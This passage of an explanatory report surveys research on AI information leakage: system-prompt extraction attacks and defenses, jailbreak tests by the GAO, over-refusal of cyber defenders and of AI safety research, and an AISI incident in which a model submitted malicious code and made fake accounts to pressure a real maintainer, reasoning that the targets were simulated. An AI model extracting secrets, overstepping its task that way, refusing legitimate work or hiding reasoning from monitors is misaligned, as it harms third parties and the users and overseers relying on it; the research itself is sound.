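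Reasoning can make a model's final answers leak less information while its full replies leak more. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports tests of four families of models that held protected records about other people. With reasoning turned on, the share of Qwen3 8B's final answers that leaked a record fell from 55 to 42 percent, but 65 percent of its replies leaked one in the answer or the reasoning trace. Across the models, between 3 and 49 percent of complete replies contained protected information only in the reasoning. An instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference.

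*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes a similar pattern in AI agents that could infer a sensitive conclusion by combining details from several tools. Turning on reasoning reduced the average leak rate in final answers from 89.4 to 81.4 percent across four models, but in some cases the conclusion appeared only in the reasoning trace. The researchers excluded GPT-5.4 from this comparison because they had no trace from it to examine.

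Developers who want to show some of a model's reasoning, which auditors may also want to see, could compromise by showing a summary. *When Reasoning Leaks Membership* (2026) examines attacks that use a model's reasoning traces to infer whether a particular text was in its training data. Condensing the traces into short summaries weakened the attack but did not eliminate it.

### Leakage from newer models

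The models that Kaneko and Baldwin tested are now old, and their query counts are a poor guide to the models of 2026. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of test to measure leakage, in bits, from eight more recent models. They told each model to protect a random number, gave it ordinary tasks that did not ask for that number, and trained a separate program to infer the number from the replies. All eight models refused every direct request for it.

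A random two-digit number contains 6.64 bits. The table shows how much of that the program recovered from seven of the models, using whichever tasks and number of replies leaked the most:

| Model | Bits recovered, out of 6.64 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.55 |
| Grok 4 | 1.43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.02 |

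These totals may combine several replies, so they are not bits per query. Like the earlier estimates, they are minimums, and the true amount can be higher. In the best case, Fairoze and colleagues recovered both digits from Claude Opus 4.6 every time, so all 6.64 bits had leaked, but the measure gives only 4.58.

Leakage varies too much between models for a single figure to describe them all. Developers also cannot assume that a more capable model leaks less, because the two models that leaked almost nothing were smaller or cheaper versions of models that leaked more.

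### Ceilings on leakage

A safe budget requires an upper bound that holds whatever the attacker does with the replies. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) gives such a bound for attackers with a limited number of queries. A system can stay within it by randomly returning some empty replies, but this would also leave some honest users without an answer.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes a method that keeps total leakage below a chosen limit by adding noise as the model writes. The method uses a fixed list of possible secrets and tracks how likely each would seem to an ideal observer of the text. This lets the researchers estimate the actual leakage by subtracting the observer's average remaining uncertainty from the initial uncertainty. Unlike evidence from a failed attack, the estimate does not depend on the attacker's skill. The researchers demonstrated the method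 on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and is tiny by current standards.

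## Experiments on language models asked for hidden instructions and secrets

Many developers use the system prompt to tell the model to keep that prompt secret. In most published experiments, attackers have obtained the secret text anyway, although this takes much longer with some models than with others.

### Why a model can repeat its instructions

A language model works on a single stretch of text, which contains the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents the application has looked up. Labels mark which parts came from the developer and which from the user. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) explains that these labels are only conventions, and that nothing in the model's architecture separates instructions from other text. The model has to learn in training which parts take priority.

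When a chatbot is given a secret and told not to reveal it, the secret and the instruction are both part of the input text for every reply. The instruction only makes the model less likely to repeat the secret, whereas a database can refuse to send a record to anyone without permission.

*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that training models to do what users ask makes them more likely to reveal their prompts. Training a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's helps, but the model may still fail on kinds of requests that the training did not cover.

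In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models for the cause of prompt leaks. They measured attention, which determines how much each earlier part of the text influences the next word. In successful attacks, attention shifted from the secrecy instruction towards the attacker's request early in the reply. The shift might not be what causes the leaks, but a defense the team built to counteract it prevented leaks about as well as the best existing defenses, which supports their explanation.

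### From GPT-3 to custom GPTs

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) dates the first systematic study to 2022, when Perez and Ribeiro got GPT-3 to disclose its prompt. The problem became widely known in 2023, when outsiders extracted the full system prompt of Microsoft's Bing Chat, including its internal codename, Sydney, and the rules for its behavior. The prompt of Snapchat's My AI was extracted the same year.

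Researchers soon found that such cases were common. Serpa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 31 of 36 commercial applications were vulnerable to attacks that included stealing their prompts, and ten of the vendors confirmed the flaws. They also cite a later study of 14,904 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions. It found 92.2 percent of them vulnerable to extraction.

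### Tests on live applications

In the broadest test of deployed products, Yang and colleagues chose 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and the agent-building services of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They sent each application a set of known extraction requests, repeating each request ten times. Overall, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their prompts, with rates on individual platforms ranging from 81 to 93.5 percent.

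Outsiders cannot easily check whether leaked instructions are real, because a model asked for its instructions might invent some. The researchers asked developers for confirmation where they could. Otherwise, they looked for the same content in at least seven of ten replies, and two people had to agree that it was a real leak. Repetition is weaker evidence than a developer's confirmation, since a model could make up similar instructions each time.

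About 52 percent of the leaked prompts, or roughly 550, contained an instruction to keep them secret. Outsiders can't see how many of the 136 applications that kept their prompts secret had such an instruction too, so these figures don't show how much it helped. But even if all 136 had one, about 80 percent of the applications with the instruction (550 of roughly 690) would have leaked.

### Tests with planted secrets

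An experimenter who plants a secret can recognize exactly when it leaks. Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. They instructed each model never to reveal the code. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to get the code through conversation.

The agent succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50, a success rate of 86 percent. The team discarded the other 17 because it could not test them by exchanging text. The agent worked unattended for about five and a half hours and got the code from 59 models that had resisted until then, so attacks of this kind need little human labor.

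The 86 percent figure is the share of models that gave the exact code at least once, not the chance that any particular request will work. It excludes partial or disguised leaks. The remaining 50 models withstood the methods that had succeeded on the others, but Serpa and colleagues do not call them secure, since other methods might work.

Deep and colleagues tested fewer models but attacked them for longer. They planted three secrets, such as a database access code, and built an attacker that made ten attempts at a time for up to 500 rounds, using earlier replies to improve later attempts. Their main tests compared defenses on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters turned off. They tested five defenses individually, including rules against revealing credentials and a screen for suspicious requests. All five looked fairly strong after 25 rounds but had failed by round 277, so a short test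 can make a defense look much better than it is.

The team also tested three models with their normal safety settings but no added defense. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed all three secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300. This comparison has two weaknesses. Each model generated the attacks against itself, so a model could have lasted longer because it was a worse attacker. The models also had no instruction to keep credentials secret, since that was one of the added defenses, so the test shows how they treat secrets that nobody has told them to protect.

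Deep and colleagues conclude that every defense relying on the model eventually failed and that only an output filter worked throughout. The filter is ordinary software that blocks any reply containing pieces of the system prompt, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Most of the team works for Swept AI, a company whose testing tools the paper recommends.

Their conclusion goes further than their results. With every defense except the filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the severity scores were too low for any of those leaks to have included a secret. The filter's perfect record is also less impressive than it sounds, because the filter and the scoring program both detected leaks by looking for pieces of the system prompt. Both could have missed a secret that the model had reworded or encoded.

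A filter can also reveal information about the secret it protects. *PromptKeeper* (2024) describes a filter that returns no answer when a reply comes too close to the secret. An attacker can make guesses and learn which ones are nearly right by seeing which get no answer. The paper proposes generating a new reply without the system prompt in those cases, so that the user gets a normal answer either way.

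### How closely these tests resemble real products

The 16-character code had no meaning, and the system prompt did not say what it was for. A model might protect a credit card number or a patient's records more carefully, and Serpa and colleagues make no claim about such secrets. Their test also left out the tools, memory and document searches of a real product. OpenRouter's catalog includes many cheap or specialized models, such as ones for role-play, so the share of models that leaked the code is not representative of the models most people use.

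Tests with planted secrets still have some bearing on real applications. Serpa and colleagues note that attacks collected in an earlier game of this kind also worked on real applications. The survey of live products found a similarly high share of leaks, but it counted applications that disclosed their instructions, and many of those had no rule against doing so. The percentage for planted secrets counts models that disclosed a code they had been told to protect.

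Tests that search replies for a planted secret can also miss leaks. Fairoze and colleagues recovered secret numbers from replies to harmless requests, because models tend to avoid a number they are told to protect, and that avoidance reveals information about it. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked far more under a detailed confidentiality policy than under a one-line instruction. However, the attack works only if the attacker knows the secret's length and if the instructions single out the value to protect. A general instruction to be discreet gave the attacker no usable information.

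### PasswordEval: releasing a secret to the right person

A chatbot that refused every request for a secret would pass all of these tests but be useless to anyone entitled to the information. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces PasswordEval, a benchmark that measures both leaks of secrets and refusals to authorized users.

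The researchers used GPT-4o to write 500 scenarios. In each one, the system prompt contains a password and a confidential detail, such as the secret ingredient of an award-winning dish. The model should reveal the detail only to a user who gives the password, and it should never reveal the password itself. They made two requests in each scenario, one with the correct password and one with a wrong password or none. They also showed the models an example of the right response to each kind of request, which made some models less likely to refuse users who gave the correct password.

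The table gives the results for seven of the twelve models, as percentages of the 500 scenarios:

| Model | Revealed neither the detail nor the password to a user without the password | Revealed the detail to a user with the password |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 95.4 |
| o3 | 100 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 94.4 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.4 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.4 | 58.4 |
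| Llama 3 3B | 87.6 | 36.8 |

The commercial models almost never leaked, but they often failed users who had the password, as GPT-4o did in 83 of 500 cases. The paper's discussion section reverses this, describing leading models as good at serving authorized users and less reliable at turning others away. The second column probably overstates these failures slightly, because the scoring program looked for the exact wording of the confidential detail and would have counted a model that revealed it in other words as failing.

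Qwen3 4B had the opposite problem. It gave the password to 36 percent of users who lacked it, though it gave the confidential detail directly to only 1.6 percent. Revealing the password is just as serious, since the user can send it back in the next message to get the detail.

A model that scores 100 percent may still leak occasionally. If it leaks nothing in 500 requests, its true leak rate could be as high as 0.6 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 45 percent chance of at least one success. Sam and colleagues also rewrote the requests to put pressure on the models. Most of the open models then leaked much more often. GPT-4o still leaked nothing, but it served fewer than half of the users who had the password.

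Turning on reasoning did not reliably help. Qwen3 14B served authorized users slightly more often with reasoning on, but Qwen3 8B leaked the password more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never leaked the password in its final answers, but the reasoning summaries that Google provides to developers often contained it.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The researchers' advice depends less on the scores. They recommend that separate software check the password, so that authorization no longer depends on how the model interprets a conversation. They also suggest that the model perhaps should not have access to the confidential information at all.

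### Refusals that contain the secret

A model can reveal a secret while refusing to reveal it. Lee and Lee (2026) found this in *Subjects, Not Authors*, a study of AI agents that handle trade documents. Their example is a certificate of origin, which states where goods come from and names the companies involved. A company might agree to share the certificate only if the names stay hidden, and the simplest way to enforce that is to put the rule in the agent's prompt.

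Lee and Lee tested nine configurations, each a model and the software that ran it. The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3 8B, a small open model. They ran each configuration five times on each of 20 adversarial tasks, for 900 trials in all. They excluded five trials because a different model had answered one of the tasks.

In 52 of the remaining 895 trials (5.8 percent), the final answer contained a protected value. The model complied in 25 of these. In the other 27 it refused but quoted the value it was refusing to disclose, so a test that counted every refusal as a success would have missed more than half of the leaks.

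Three of the nine configurations never leaked. Lee and Lee say this shows "output discipline, not protection", because the protected value was in the model's input in every trial. Only the model's own behavior kept it out of the answer. No leaks in 100 trials is also compatible with a true leak rate of about 3 percent, or possibly higher because the trials repeated the same 20 tasks. The results can't be used to rank the models either, because the configurations differed in how they delivered the rule and which tools they offered.

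In a separate experiment, the researchers ran 105 requests whose results contained protected fields and checked whether the protected values were in the data to be sent to a model. No model was involved. When the rule protecting the fields was only in a prompt, the values were in that data all 105 times. When software removed the fields first, the values were there none of the 105 times, so an attacker could not have persuaded a model to reveal them from that data.

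This approach also has a serious limitation, because the software removed only specified fields, while trade documents contain remarks, descriptions and scanned pages as well. The researchers built cases with protected values in these places. In all seven cases where they could detect an exposed value automatically, the software had missed it. They did not measure how much of a typical trade document consists of such material.

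### What a leaked system prompt is worth

Yang and colleagues also examined what the leaked prompts of live applications contained. An application could fall into several of their categories:

| Content of the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| The application's tasks and operating rules | 100% |
| Workflow details, such as how it uses its tools | 5.1% |
| Material from its knowledge base, including private documents | 4.7% |
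| The developer's personal details | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% |
| Internal rules for defending the model | 0.8% |

The access secrets are the most dangerous, and they appeared in about 17 applications. An API key is a password that one program uses to access another. The developer of a popular travel planner had put the API key for a mapping service in the system prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service on the developer's account without having to attack the chatbot again.

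Disclosing private documents and personal details is also harmful, whatever the attacker does next. The operating rules are mainly valuable to competitors, who could use them to copy the application. If a product is little more than a well-written prompt, those rules may account for most of its value.

Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. The other four platforms acknowledged the reports but did not formally rate them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reports that some companies now voluntarily publish certain prompts. However, *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) found that the published text it examined was much shorter than the leaked version.

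It is less clear whether behavioral rules help an attacker. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* describes a bank chatbot instructed to limit transactions to $5,000 a day and warns that attackers who learn the limit could get around it. They could do so only if the chatbot enforces the limit, rather than the bank's payment software. The same document states elsewhere that disclosure is not the real risk and that developers should not leave authorization checks to the model.

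OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the rules just by using the application and watching how it responds, so a leaked prompt would mostly save them time. Attackers don't even have to ask some products for their prompts. Serpa and colleagues report that public collections already contain the system prompts of more than 30 products, including the programming tools Cursor and Replit.

One reason to take the rules more seriously is that they can point an attacker to a weak spot. Yang and colleagues describe a reported flaw in Windsurf, an AI programming tool, where attackers could learn from the leaked prompt how to misuse a poorly protected tool and obtain sensitive files. The tool's poor protection was the underlying flaw, but the prompt made it easier to find and exploit. They also argue that leaked defense rules would let attackers design requests to avoid them, though they did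 not test this.

According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, the entry in OWASP's 2026 list is now called Hidden Context Exposure and also covers tool descriptions and retrieved documents. The entry similarly describes exposure as amplifying other attacks, with consequences that range from trivial to critical.

Direct evidence for this amplifying effect is scarce. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) provides the closest result: attacks on AI agents succeeded 4.1 percent more often when the attacker knew the names of the user and the model, and slightly less often when the attacker guessed the names wrong. A system prompt that describes an application's defenses could help an attacker much more than these names did. To test this, researchers would have to give equally skilled attackers the same target,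 with and without its system prompt, and let both groups use the application long enough to discover what they could on their own.

Incident records cannot yet fill the gap. OWASP collected 7,714 public incidents for its 2026 list and ranked prompt injection first, though it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that OWASP thinks the count is low because companies work hard to stop such attacks. Alternatively, many attacks may do too little damage for anyone to report them.

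## Experiments on refusals and on models' accounts of their own limits

When a chatbot refuses a request, the person learns that the request crossed some boundary. If the chatbot gives a reason, the reason may also reveal where that boundary is.

The shop chatbot needs a manager's approval for refunds above $50. If a customer knows only that the limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000, and the chatbot reveals only whether it can approve a particular amount, the customer can find the limit in ten questions by halving the range each time. If the chatbot explains that refunds above $50 need a manager, the customer needs only one question. Knowing the limit doesn't help the customer much as long as the shop's payment software enforces it.

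The limits on what a language model will discuss are harder to map, because they don't lie along a single scale and a model may answer a request on one occasion and refuse it on the next. But no separate system, such as payment software, enforces them. When the protected information is itself dangerous, the reply does the damage, and only a safety classifier could stop it after the model has produced it.

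### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) secretly tested whether chatbots would help someone plan an attack. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In less than 12 hours, each chatbot produced information that GAO judged feasible to use in an attack.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's account of the full report, describes how GAO tested four chatbots. GAO randomly assigned two to a bombing scenario and two to a scenario about the electrical grid. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They planned to end each test when the chatbot had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. All four chatbots refused the first prompts, which had been prepared in advance. The investigators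 then based each new prompt on the chatbot's earlier answers and got past the safeguards with techniques that GAO calls common and did not publish.

This was adaptive querying, and it succeeded where the prepared prompts had failed. But the tests can't show how much the refusals helped the team, because the improvised prompts may have been better for other reasons. To find out, GAO would have needed a second team that improvised just as freely without seeing any replies.

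GAO reports that its prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, with responses including denials, removed information and suspended accounts. But according to Brinsa, one company suspended the investigators' account only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history a day later, and GAO could not tell whether the deletions were deliberate or errors.

OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and that three, less than 1 percent, fell short of its current policy. This does not contradict GAO's result, because GAO judged what a person could learn from the whole conversation. Three bad replies may be enough to produce that result, and so may a series of replies that each look acceptable.

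GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. It did not build or attack anything, and it could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. It called information viable if a person could probably carry out a plan based on it, even though the attack might not succeed. GAO notes that none of the information was new, but it was worried that the chatbots assembled it in hours, when a person might have needed weeks or months.

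GAO tested each chatbot only once, so the results don't show how often such attempts succeed. They can't be used to rank the companies either, because GAO did not reveal which chatbot was which and gave the chatbots different scenarios. The companies say they have changed their products since the spring.

### Refusals to people defending their own systems

A developer could respond to the GAO tests by training models to refuse more readily, but that would also affect people with good reasons to ask. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organizers had approved the exercise, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 291 requests (12.2 percent).

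Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent. By task, the models refused 43.8 percent of requests for help with hardening a system, which means closing its weaknesses before an attacker finds them, 34.3 percent of requests to analyze malicious software, and none of the requests about reading logs.

These figures include replies that deflected the question or gave only generic advice, so the share of outright refusals is probably lower. Campbell and colleagues detected all of these replies by searching for typical phrases. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

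When students told the models that they were authorized, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, the models refused 21.8 percent of their requests, compared with 11.6 percent of other requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned that attackers often claim to be authorized. A third possibility is that students explained themselves mainly when they were asking for something that looked bad.

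To test this, the researchers removed the statements of authorization and tried the same tasks again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent, which suggests that the statements themselves were causing refusals. But the researchers describe rewording the requests that the models had refused. If they reran only those, chance would account for some of the fall, because a model that sometimes refuses a request may well answer it on a second try, whatever the wording.

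These percentages are also based on few conversations. The published rates imply that only about 140 of the 2,390 conversations contained a statement of authorization, and that the models refused about 30 of those. The highest rate in the study, 50 percent for requests that combined such a statement with security terms such as "exploit" or "payload", is based on about ten conversations.

The same arithmetic weakens the paper's claim that this vocabulary drives refusals. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests with such terms and 11.2 percent of those without, but only about 120 conversations contained the terms, and they account for about 37 of the 291 refusals. In roughly seven out of eight refusals, the student had used none of the listed words. This fits the researchers' own analysis, in which a program that predicted refusals from the meaning of the whole request did well, while one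 that used only the security terms and the statements of authorization did little better than guessing. A student would have had trouble working out why a request was refused unless the model explained its refusal.

A model can reasonably give little weight to a claim of authorization, because an attacker can easily type one. Counting the claim against the user is harder to defend, because it penalizes honest people for explaining themselves. Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorization into account, and they point out that in real security work it is explicit, auditable and tied to a person's role. A claim made in a chat is explicit, but the model can't audit it without information from outside the conversation, such as whether the developer has verified the account.

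Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers, since attackers can switch to a model without safeguards, while defenders often have to use the models their employer allows. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the work by hand. An AI agent responding to a break-in on its own may get a refusal partway through, leave the system exposed and report that it has finished. The researchers did not test agents, so this is a prediction.

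Refusals can also hinder work on AI safety. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a technical report by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), describes no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research.

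### Whether models can predict their own refusals

If a model could describe its limits correctly, honest users would waste fewer requests and auditors would have less to test. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) measured how accurately models predict their own refusals. He assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each with two paraphrases. The requests ranged from plainly safe questions to plainly harmful ones taken from AdvBench, an existing collection. He asked each model whether it would refuse the request and how confident it was, on a scale from 1 to 5. He then made the same request in a fresh conversation, where the model had no record of its prediction, and compared its response with the prediction.

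The table shows how often the predictions were right, in percent. The last four columns sort the requests by what the model actually did:

| Model | All requests | Nearly always answered | Usually answered | Usually refused | Nearly always refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 96.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 95.8 |
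| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 98.9 |

Accuracy drops sharply in the two middle columns, where the model refused some versions of a request and answered others. Each request had three versions, so "usually" means two out of three, and always guessing the more common response would give 67 percent accuracy. The two Claude models did somewhat better than that, and GPT-5.2 and Llama did about the same as the fixed guess.

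Gondil concludes that models' behavior is rarely ambiguous, because he found almost no requests that a model refused between 40 and 60 percent of the time. But the design nearly guarantees this result, since three responses per request can only give a refusal rate of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. GPT-5.2 gave mixed responses to 75 of the 300 requests.

The high overall scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the responses were easy to predict. According to Gondil, models refused 0.3 percent of the requests he had labeled borderline and 57 percent of those labeled likely harmful. If they also answered every request safer than borderline and refused every plainly harmful one, a person who knew nothing about the models could predict refusals only for the two most harmful levels and be right about 93 percent of the time, the same score as Claude Sonnet 4.

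The models may therefore have been judging how harmful a request looked rather than drawing on special knowledge of themselves. Gondil describes the results as introspection, but he did not rule out this simpler explanation. One way to test it would be to have each model predict the other models' refusals. If a model predicted its own refusals no better than another model could, it would have no special knowledge of its limits.

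Claude Sonnet 4 made 63 errors, and in 60 of them it predicted a refusal and then answered. Llama also predicted many refusals that did not occur, so anyone relying on its predictions would think it much stricter than it is. An attacker who relied on them might give up too early, and an auditor might record a safeguard that does not exist. The attacker can easily correct the mistake by making the request. An auditor can also test a single request, but wants to know about all the requests nobody has tried yet, and an accurate self-report would have been most useful for those.

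GPT-5.2 predicted 45 refusals that did not happen and failed to predict 55 that did. It had given the highest confidence rating to 80 percent of these wrong predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence ratings were much more reliable. It gave the top rating to 85 percent of its predictions, and 98.3 percent of those were right. Gondil suggests that developers could trust such predictions and send the rest to a person for review. This would work poorly with Llama, whose most confident predictions were right only 76.3 percent of the time, less often than its predictions overall. A developer has to compare a model's confidence with its behavior before relying on it, and would presumably have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

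All these scores depend on what counts as a refusal. Claude and GPT models often decline one part of a request and help with another, and Gondil counted these partial refusals as refusals. When he counted only complete refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9 to 56.8 percent, well below Llama's 79.7. He writes that his main findings hold under both definitions, but the models' ranking changes. Part of the problem may be that the question requires a yes-or-no answer, and neither answer is correct when a model would help with only half of a request.

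### A model that called an attack harmful and carried it out

A model can refuse a request in one reply, but many models now work for hours on a single task. AISI has tested whether models' answers to questions reliably predict what they do during these long tasks.

The research followed an incident in July 2026, when AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a simulated network. The model had internet access and was running without its safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI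 (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. A natural explanation is that it had too little information to know they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the model's work until just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some runs they let the model continue the task, with a simulator in place of the internet. In others they instead asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

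The added information changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the clearest case, and the others were Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and the two Opus models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

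The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. In its reasoning, it noted more often than the other models that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The researchers think this may partly explain its restraint. If so, its good behavior in the experiment is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it recognized the simulation too often for its results to be informative.

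The researchers asked Mythos 5 about the attack, not about what it would do, and it answered correctly, so strictly speaking it did not give a false account of itself. An auditor who inferred from that answer that the model would hold back would be mistaken. Gondil's study also compared models' answers in one conversation with their behavior in the next, but there the two matched most of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not check this because they lacked detailed information about the training.

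### What auditors learned by asking

Questioning the model was still useful to AISI. If the researchers had only watched it attack, they could not have ruled out that it had overlooked or misunderstood the added information. Its answers showed that it could draw the right conclusion from the same summary when asked.

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, every model sometimes gave reasons that could not support its answer. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although a person who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue, and the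 researchers found none that supported the opposite conclusion. Honest mistakes would presumably go in both directions, so this one-sidedness is some of their best evidence for what they call motivated reasoning.

However, an auditor who had only asked the model questions would have been reassured. AISI's method worked because the researchers could put the model back in the same situation, vary what it knew and compare its answers with its actions. They also worked closely with Anthropic, which made the model and published its own analysis. They are giving the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation organization, for a separate review.

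### Hiding a reasoning trace and penalizing it

The researchers could also read the full reasoning traces of all the models, which ordinary users can't see. In runs where a model attacked, possible harm to real people came up in only 11 to 57 percent of the traces, depending on the model.

A reasoning trace is a kind of self-report, and like other self-reports it can mislead, even when it discusses the danger. In a separate incident, a Mythos 5 model went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's automatic monitor would probably not have flagged this behavior, because the model's reasoning would have appeared to justify it.

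Attackers in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment needed far fewer queries when they could see the model's reasoning traces, which is a reason to hide them, but traces are still valuable to auditors. A developer can resolve much of this conflict without changing what the model writes, by hiding the trace from users while letting its own monitors and outside auditors read it. Web servers similarly keep the details of errors in a private log.

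Penalizing a model during training for what its trace contains can change what the model writes. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut on a task, the model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it might take as many as before and stop mentioning them. The traces would mention fewer shortcuts in both cases, so a developer who checked only the traces could not tell which had happened. Auditors who get a hidden trace from the developer still cannot recover reasoning that the model has learned to leave out.

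## Which design rules carry over to AI systems, and where the comparison fails

Most of the failures in servers and help desks involved breaking at least one of six design rules. Some of these rules are easy to apply to an AI system, but others depend on features that a language model lacks.

| Rule | Evidence | Use in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Fail uniformly | Strong for servers, thin for chatbots | Easy when software blocks a request, hard when the model writes the refusal |
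| Verify before processing | Proofs for encrypted messages | Works for who sent a request, not for whether it is harmful |
| Keep from the answering part whatever it must not tell | Strong, including direct tests on AI systems | Works for passwords and records, not for what a model learned in training |
| Let code outside the conversation make the authorization check | Strong, from test calls, breaches and experiments | Works for actions and records |
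| Count and limit failed attempts | Strong where a failure is unmistakable | Needs a way to recognize a failed attempt |
| Give detailed reasons through another channel to people who have proved their identity | Mostly expert advice and common practice | Works for customers and auditors whom the developer can verify |

### Identical refusals

The ROBOT scan is strong evidence that servers should give the same reply no matter why a request fails. A developer of an AI system can easily do this when separate software blocks a request, because that software can send a fixed message. A model's own refusals vary much more. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) uses a list of 208 phrases to recognize them automatically.

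A developer could detect refusals and replace each one with the same sentence. That would hide which defense had responded, but it would also remove useful explanations and any help the model had given with the rest of a partly declined request. An attacker would still see that the request had failed. In the example of the shop's refund limit, hiding the reason adds little protection because the attacker needs only ten questions instead of one.

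When ML-KEM receives a bad message, it returns a random-looking key instead of visibly failing. A chatbot would do the equivalent by giving a plausible but false answer instead of refusing. ML-KEM can do this safely because honest users almost never receive the substitute key. The models in the cyber defense competition refused about one in eight legitimate requests, so false answers would have gone to students trying to secure their systems. This would also conflict with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Its five core values include honesty and transparency, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements.

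### Checks before the model reads a request

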